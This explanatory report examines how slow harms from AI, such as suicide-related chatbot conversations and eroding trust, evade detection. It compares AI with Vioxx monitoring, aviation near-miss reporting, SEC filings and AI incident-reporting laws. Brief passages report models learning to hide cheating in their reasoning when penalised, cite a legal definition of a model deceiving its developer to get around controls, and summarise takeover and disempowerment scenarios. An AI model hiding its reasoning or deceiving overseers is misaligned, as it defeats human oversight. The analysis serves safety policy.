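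One estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all American chatbot users gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on an interpretation of OpenAI's test results, the estimate assumes that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

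The total therefore rose by about 70%, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. A newspaper could report that chatbots were doing more harm than ever, OpenAI could reply that they were becoming safer to use, and both would be accurate.

These numbers depend heavily on OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT, which the researchers apply to every other chatbot, including the companion apps that feature in some of the lawsuits. OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary ones may have been lower throughout. The researchers give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure rose while the harm per conversation fell. They count conversations, not injuries or deaths, and most people who received a bad reply may not have been harmed.

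### Why incident databases miss slow harm

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. Researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations with AI about suicide in 2024, but a search of the AI Incident Database for that year found only two incidents that met their definition. Both were deaths, whereas the other conversations left journalists nothing to report.

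Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a database:

1. The harm happens in a way that somebody can detect.
2. Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

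Differences at each stage multiply. If a robotaxi crash has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, about 26% of such crashes will end up in the database. If a slow harm has a 30% chance at each stage, fewer than one case in 1,000 will. Even if both happened equally often, anyone who counted the entries would conclude that crashes were hundreds of times more common.

As an example of a harm that would rarely be detected, the researchers describe a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant knows only that a bank has refused her a loan. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the bank eventually replaces the system without anyone noticing the pattern.

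Jiao and colleagues gathered 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could have harmed, someone under 18. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, most of them presumably involving fake images that somebody could find and report. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation is four times as common as addiction, because growing dependence and subtle persuasion happen in private and seldom produce an event to report.

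They also acknowledge that their sources are mainly in English, that one product can generate many entries, and that every account comes from a journalist, regulator, company or lawyer rather than the child. None of the 1,331 incidents went into their category for the erosion of trust in public information. Each incident could have only one code for its effect on society, so other effects may have taken priority, but it is also hard to imagine a single reported incident of eroding trust.

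If a database could not have recorded a harm, an empty category is not evidence for or against the harm's existence. The bias in these databases is a reason to look for slow harms with surveys and experiments, though these may find none.

### What companies tell their investors

Company filings have a similar gap. US law requires companies listed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these filings had mentioned the kinds of harm the companies' AI systems later caused.

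The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted each incident into one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and sorted the companies' statements about AI risks in the same way. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers then looked at the filings in force before the incident and the next one after it. In the other cases, no listed company was involved or the filings were missing. They counted an incident's risk type as disclosed if the company mentioned that type in its next filing or reported the incident itself.

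One of their examples is an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, which owns Google, had already warned investors about that type of risk. It did not warn them, before or afterwards, about the type of risk that led the Turkish news outlets to lose traffic.

The same pattern appeared across the whole collection. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and security flaws, but for 2% of what the researchers call social system harms (four of 169 incidents). These harms cover damage to shared information, disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. Since 2016, disclosure has improved a great deal for system failures but has barely changed for social system harms.

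Some companies disclose far more than others, which could have created a misleading gap between the two kinds of harm, so the researchers compared them within the same companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type before 66% of its system failures but before none of its social system harms. Results for Meta and Microsoft were similar.

The most likely explanation is that investors care about harms that will cost the company money. Somebody injured by a faulty product can sue, but a citizen who is slightly worse informed has no claim against anyone. This fits the fall in Meta's shares after a verdict made legal costs more likely. But the researchers could observe only what companies disclosed, so they cannot rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies didn't report it.

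The study also measures disclosure rather than correction. A company can warn investors about a risk every year and do nothing to reduce it. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. A company can also fix a fault it never disclosed. Many of the matches depend on a general sentence about AI, and only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the incident. The 67% and 2% figures therefore don't show what share of system failures and social harms companies corrected.

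Disclosure may still lead to correction in some industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after their owners had to include safety records in financial filings. But nobody has a count of damage to public knowledge comparable to a mine's count of injuries. The Allmendinger study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

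### Could slow harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most accounts of existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, involve a decisive event such as a powerful system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that a catastrophe could also be accumulative. In her scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually worsen. None would be catastrophic alone, but together they would weaken the institutions that help a society recover, until it collapsed from a shock it could once have survived.

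*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different route, in which people gradually lose influence without a collapse or a hostile AI. Companies and governments now need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. AI systems might also produce much of the culture that shapes what people want, which would make it harder for people to object. Each step could seem sensible to whoever took it, because a company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that replaced them.

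In both arguments, slow harm is dangerous partly because it is hard to detect. In the earlier debate about warning shots, people assumed that a failure would eventually cause alarm, but a gradual loss of influence might never include a single event bad enough to do so.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes the harms worse, but none that slows them. People notice that their lives are changing, argue about the reasons, form movements and vote. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

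Governments imposed age limits on social media without proof of harm, which supports Jedlička's view. But opposition doesn't always work, and most Australian children kept using the apps. Jedlička also doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

The disagreement is largely about whether societies repair damage faster than it builds up. In an invented model, AI adds two units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and an accumulated total of 100 would be catastrophic. If people repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, it levels off at 20. If they repair only 1%, it reaches 100 after about 69 years. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios set the repair rate close to zero without justification. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the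 repair rate would itself fall as people lost influence over the institutions that do the repairing. That concern is coherent, but nobody has measured the rate of damage or the rate of repair, so the argument cannot yet support a confident forecast.

Some of the feared harms may turn out to be small. Four weeks of daily conversation with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on people's psychological health. Economists have not seen the widespread job losses that many people predicted. Several harms add up to a catastrophe only if they are large enough or make one another worse, and listing possible harms does not show that either condition is met.

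A null result should be more reassuring when the study was more likely to find the harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots increase loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. If a study with an 80% chance of detecting that effect finds nothing, that estimate should drop to about 17%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting it, as in a simple comparison the size of Guingrich and Graziano's, the estimate should drop only to about 47%. If nobody has run a study, it should stay at 50%.

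## Can the time-to-signal be shortened?

Much of the evidence against Vioxx was already in ordinary medical records. Doctors, pharmacies and hospitals had recorded who took the drug and who had heart attacks, but nobody routinely compared the two. Researchers have since used such records to estimate how soon routine monitoring would have detected the risk.

### Finding Vioxx in old records

The simplest method uses no data on who took the drug. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals from 1997 to early 2006. They used 1997 and 1998, before Vioxx or Celebrex went on sale, as the baseline. They kept a running total of how far admissions rose above it, so that several slightly high months in a row could trigger an alarm. They set the threshold so that chance alone would trigger an alarm about once in 50 months.

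The alarm first went off in January 2000, eight months after the launch of Vioxx, when the heart attack rate was 9% above normal. It went off again that November and stayed on for 48 months, until just after Merck withdrew the drug. Admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and aneurysms did not follow the same pattern, so the hospitals had not simply become busier.

The match with the drug's dates is striking, but nobody could have seen it in January 2000. The hospitals would have known only that heart attacks had risen slightly in midwinter, when they are usually more common. This test compared every month with the same average, so it did not adjust for the season. The yearly rate had also risen by more than 4% between 1997 and 1998, before either drug was available.

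The later rise was probably too large for the drugs alone to have caused. Heart attack admissions were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale. American pharmacies filled about 52 million prescriptions for Vioxx and Celebrex in 2001. If each prescription lasted a month, 4% or 5% of Americans over 45 were taking either drug at any one time. Even if both drugs doubled the risk, and their users already had twice the usual risk, heart attacks would have risen by only about 9%.

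The rate of one false alarm in 50 months is for a single illness. At that rate, a system monitoring 100 illnesses would produce two false alarms a month in Boston alone.

Records that link prescriptions to the same patients' illnesses are more informative. Patadia and colleagues used European databases covering 30 million people and found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use as without it. Voluntary reports to the World Health Organization did not cross the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. But the researchers did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and their estimate later fell to about 2 times. Records can also take six months to a year to reach researchers, so a real monitoring system might not have detected the signal until 2001.

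Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated their two British analyses with only the data from the first year of sales, then the first two years, and so on. The comparison between patients showed a clear risk after three years, and the comparison of each patient's recent and earlier use showed a clear risk after two years. After one year, the comparison between patients gave a relative risk of 0.51, with a confidence interval (0.06 to 4.33) too wide to distinguish protection from harm.

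At two years, the second method gave a relative risk of 3.94, more than double its final estimate of 1.83. An early estimate has to be large to stand out from chance, so the first one that does is often too high. Rising prescriptions also inflate this method's estimates, and prescriptions for a successful new drug nearly always rise. The method could therefore make a harmless new drug look dangerous when monitoring matters most. A Danish study that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite used a method that corrects for this trend and still found a signal after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for a conventional comparison in the same records.

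Monitoring also means repeatedly testing a growing set of data. Testing it 20 times at the usual 5% level gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied one to old insurance records from nine American health plans, which had about eight million members according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. The test detected four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began. Two allergy drugs included as harmless controls raised no alarm. This is only mildly reassuring, since a method with a 30% false-alarm rate would pass both checks about half the time.

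Even though all these researchers knew which drug and which illness to look for, none of their methods would reliably have detected the harm sooner than the VIGOR trial, whose results Merck had ten months after the launch. Better monitoring might instead have led to a faster response. Merck blamed VIGOR's result on naproxen, but it could not easily have used that explanation for a study that compared the same patients on and off Vioxx. American pharmacies filled about 107 million Vioxx prescriptions, 56 million of them after the end of 2001, so a withdrawal at that point would have prevented about half of the drug's use in the United States.

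### What the FDA gained in 2007

David Graham, the FDA scientist who estimated the drug's toll, told the Senate in 2004 that the agency could not protect Americans from another Vioxx. "We are virtually defenseless," he said, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. McClellan (2007), who had run the FDA while Vioxx was on sale, described the withdrawal in *Drug Safety Reform at the FDA* as a key reason Congress was preparing the agency's biggest reforms in at least a decade.

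Congress passed the reforms that September. The FDA can now order a company to study a drug already on sale, add a safety warning, or restrict how doctors prescribe it. Companies also have to register most drug trials and post the results publicly, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable trial.

With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a placebo-controlled trial of Vioxx in 2001. It might not have done so, since it did not even ask for one when it changed the label in 2002.

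The same law required the FDA to build a monitoring system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the FDA's calculations on them and send back summaries. By 2016, the system held data on 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

A system of that size would have quickly collected enough cases to distinguish Vioxx's harm from chance. In 2001, about two million Americans were probably taking the drug at any time, so a database covering 110 million people would have included roughly 800,000 of them. If they normally had five heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, the 27 expected cases needed to detect a doubling would have accumulated in about three days. The records would have taken much longer to arrive, and researchers would still have had to rule out confounding.

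The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* reported that the pilot version of Sentinel had tracked suspected harms but had not identified new ones. Tracking would have been enough for Vioxx, because the VIGOR trial had already given people reason to suspect heart attacks. It is less useful for a harm that nobody suspects.

It is harder to establish how often Sentinel has changed a decision, partly because a useful finding may be that no change is needed. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Using the pilot system, it found that bleeding did not appear more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably been more likely to report bleeding when the drug was new. The FDA did not change its advice, so a count of new warnings would miss this benefit.

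Making reports easier to file can also improve monitoring. In a trial described in The Scientist, 26 clinicians who had reported no drug reactions in the previous year got software that could send a report straight from a patient's chart. They filed 217 reports in five months. But such software helps only when a doctor suspects the drug, which seldom happened with Vioxx.

### How aviation learns from failures

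Airliners carry flight recorders from their first day in service, before anyone knows what will go wrong, so investigators do not have to persuade the manufacturer to start collecting data after a crash. The NTSB is also independent of the FAA, which has a reason to defend an aircraft it has certified. The board looks for causes and recommends changes, as it did for the DC-10's cargo door, but it cannot order them.

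Pilots can report mistakes that did no damage. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalize the pilot. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system gives pilots a selfish reason to admit mistakes and keeps their reports away from the agency that could punish them.

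Voluntary reporting depends on pilots reporting the right facts, which a Lion Air captain failed to do the day before the first 737 MAX crash. Voluntary reports also don't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Such a system would be useful for AI agents, whose failures often leave only a log. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use to trace a pilot's error back through supervision and company practice. For an AI agent, Ezell and colleagues look for the immediate error, the circumstances that prompted it, and the design or training that made it likely.

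One example is a customer-service agent that usually gives good advice by looking up a customer's past orders. When too many requests reach the order system, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice. Someone who read only the conversation might blame the model, but a log of the failed lookup would show the real cause.

An AI system's written reasoning is less dependable than a flight recorder. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task. Strong penalties of this kind could lead models to hide the behaviour. Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning may therefore damage the record that investigators would later need.

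### Measuring a slow harm

Logs are little help in detecting harm that builds up gradually, without a distinct incident. If daily conversations with a chatbot slowly make some teenagers depressed, the log of each conversation may look harmless. Researchers would need to know who used which chatbots, for how long, and how those people fared compared with similar people who did not use them.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and over what period. A question in this form might be, "Among 13- to 17-year-olds who talk to a companion chatbot every day, how many develop depression within a year?" The wording shows which records are missing. Companies may know how many teenagers use their chatbots daily, and doctors or surveys can count cases of depression, but usually nobody can link the two.

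The researchers also set a rule that the analyst should decline to answer if experts' plausible estimates span more than a factor of 100. In their own trials, they could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Such a result is useful because a regulator can learn from it which records to demand. But the method tracks harms that somebody has already thought of, and the researchers acknowledge that it will not reveal new ways AI causes harm.

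An exposure record would have to include the product version as well as the hours of use. OpenAI's sycophantic update was available for less than a week. If researchers knew only that someone had used ChatGPT in April 2025, they could not tell whether that person had used the updated version.

Even perfect records would not remove confounding, since lonely teenagers may be more likely to sign up for social media. The best remedy is to delay a feature for a randomly chosen group of people. Facebook's gradual arrival at colleges accidentally created a similar comparison, and companies already release many updates in stages to catch technical faults. To detect harm this way, they would have to choose at random who gets the update at each stage, measure people's health as well as their clicks, and wait long enough for the harm to develop.

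Suppose a feature worsens teenagers' mood by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that at z = 3 takes about 7,200 teenagers with the feature and 7,200 without. To capture effects on groups of friends, a company could release the feature town by town. Teenagers in the same town tend to resemble one another, which might triple the number needed. If half the towns got the feature a year later than the rest, surveying 100 teenagers in each of about 430 towns would then be enough.

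Any large AI company could afford to delay a feature in some towns. If the feature earned $600 million a year, withholding it from 2% of users for a year would cost about $12 million. The delay would have to last long enough for the harm to appear. A two-week test cannot reveal a harm that takes ten months to develop, though researchers might find early signs in people's sleep or in how often they see friends. Teenagers in the towns still waiting for the feature might also switch to a rival's version, which would shrink the difference between the groups. A regulator could prevent that by requiring rivals to delay similar features in the same towns.

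When a company releases a feature to everybody at once, teenagers face the same possible harm as they would in an experiment, but nobody learns from it. This is a reason to run the experiment even though some people would object to experimenting on teenagers. Parents should certainly have a say in the surveys.

Outside researchers need access to the results, since Merck and Meta both held unfavourable findings that the public saw only later. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This is a real advance, but it doesn't give researchers the right to run experiments, and the data they request can't provide a comparison group if there never was one.

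### What companies must report

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The table lists these duties as of December 2026, based mainly on accounts by Sidhu and colleagues and by Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities | High-risk rules postponed |
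| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |
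| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The National Law Review reported in July that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Article 73 therefore probably has little to apply to yet. According to Mengesha and colleagues, none of these laws requires the reports to be made public, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI.

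California's definition covers four kinds of event. The first two are deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control over a model and those that follow unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. No harm has to occur, so this is the closest these laws come to a duty to report near misses. But an agent that broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer or injuring anybody could fall outside all four.

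Slow harms mostly fall outside these laws too. A doctor's loss of skill, a graduate's missing job offer and a reader's growing distrust of the news are not incidents under any of them. California's definition would not normally include a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. The EU's definition is wider. It counts harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a company might have to report such a death if it accepted that its model had contributed.

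The main weakness of incident reporting for slow harms is that the duty to report begins only after somebody has linked the harm to the product. Drug regulators, by contrast, accept reports from doctors who only suspect that a drug caused harm.

Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people. One lonely user is not a serious incident, and it is unclear how many would add up to one. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that tracking harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report requires surveys and company data. The EU already requires developers of high-risk systems and the most powerful models to monitor their products after release, but it does not specify how they should analyse the results, so a company could comply by counting complaints. A better rule would require companies to measure particular outcomes in a delayed-release group and publish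 the results.

### Objections to watching more closely

Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than a list of prescriptions. Removing names may not protect people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Sentinel's approach of sending the calculation to the records would reduce this danger, because outsiders would see only totals. For a delayed-release study, researchers could often use just the date each person received the feature and their survey answers, without collecting any conversations.

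Closer monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 combinations of features and harms, 100 of which are real, and detects half of the real ones. If confounding makes 5% of the harmless combinations look dangerous, the regulator will get 50 true alarms and 495 false ones. Each alarm could trigger a randomised test, which would cost little and clear most of the harmless features. Banning a feature after each alarm would be foolish, since most of the alarms would be false.

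People who run monitoring systems can also become numb to alarms, yet automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitors reported 38% of the incidents. Those were technical failures, which leave much clearer traces than a change in a person's mood.

Reporting duties, like the threat of lawsuits, may discourage companies from looking for harm. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who report, but blanket immunity would let a company report a dangerous feature and keep selling it. For slow harms, it makes more sense to require companies to test for them, as the FDA now can. A company would then gain nothing by not looking. It could still design a weak test, so outsiders should approve the design before the results come in.

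Finally, an early signal is wasted if nobody has to act on it. Clinical trials handle this better than most monitoring systems because an independent board watches the results and can recommend stopping the trial, as happened with APPROVe. A delayed-release study could work the same way. Before the release, the company and its regulator would agree on how much decline in the early group's mental health would require the company to switch the feature off, and an independent board would see the results first.
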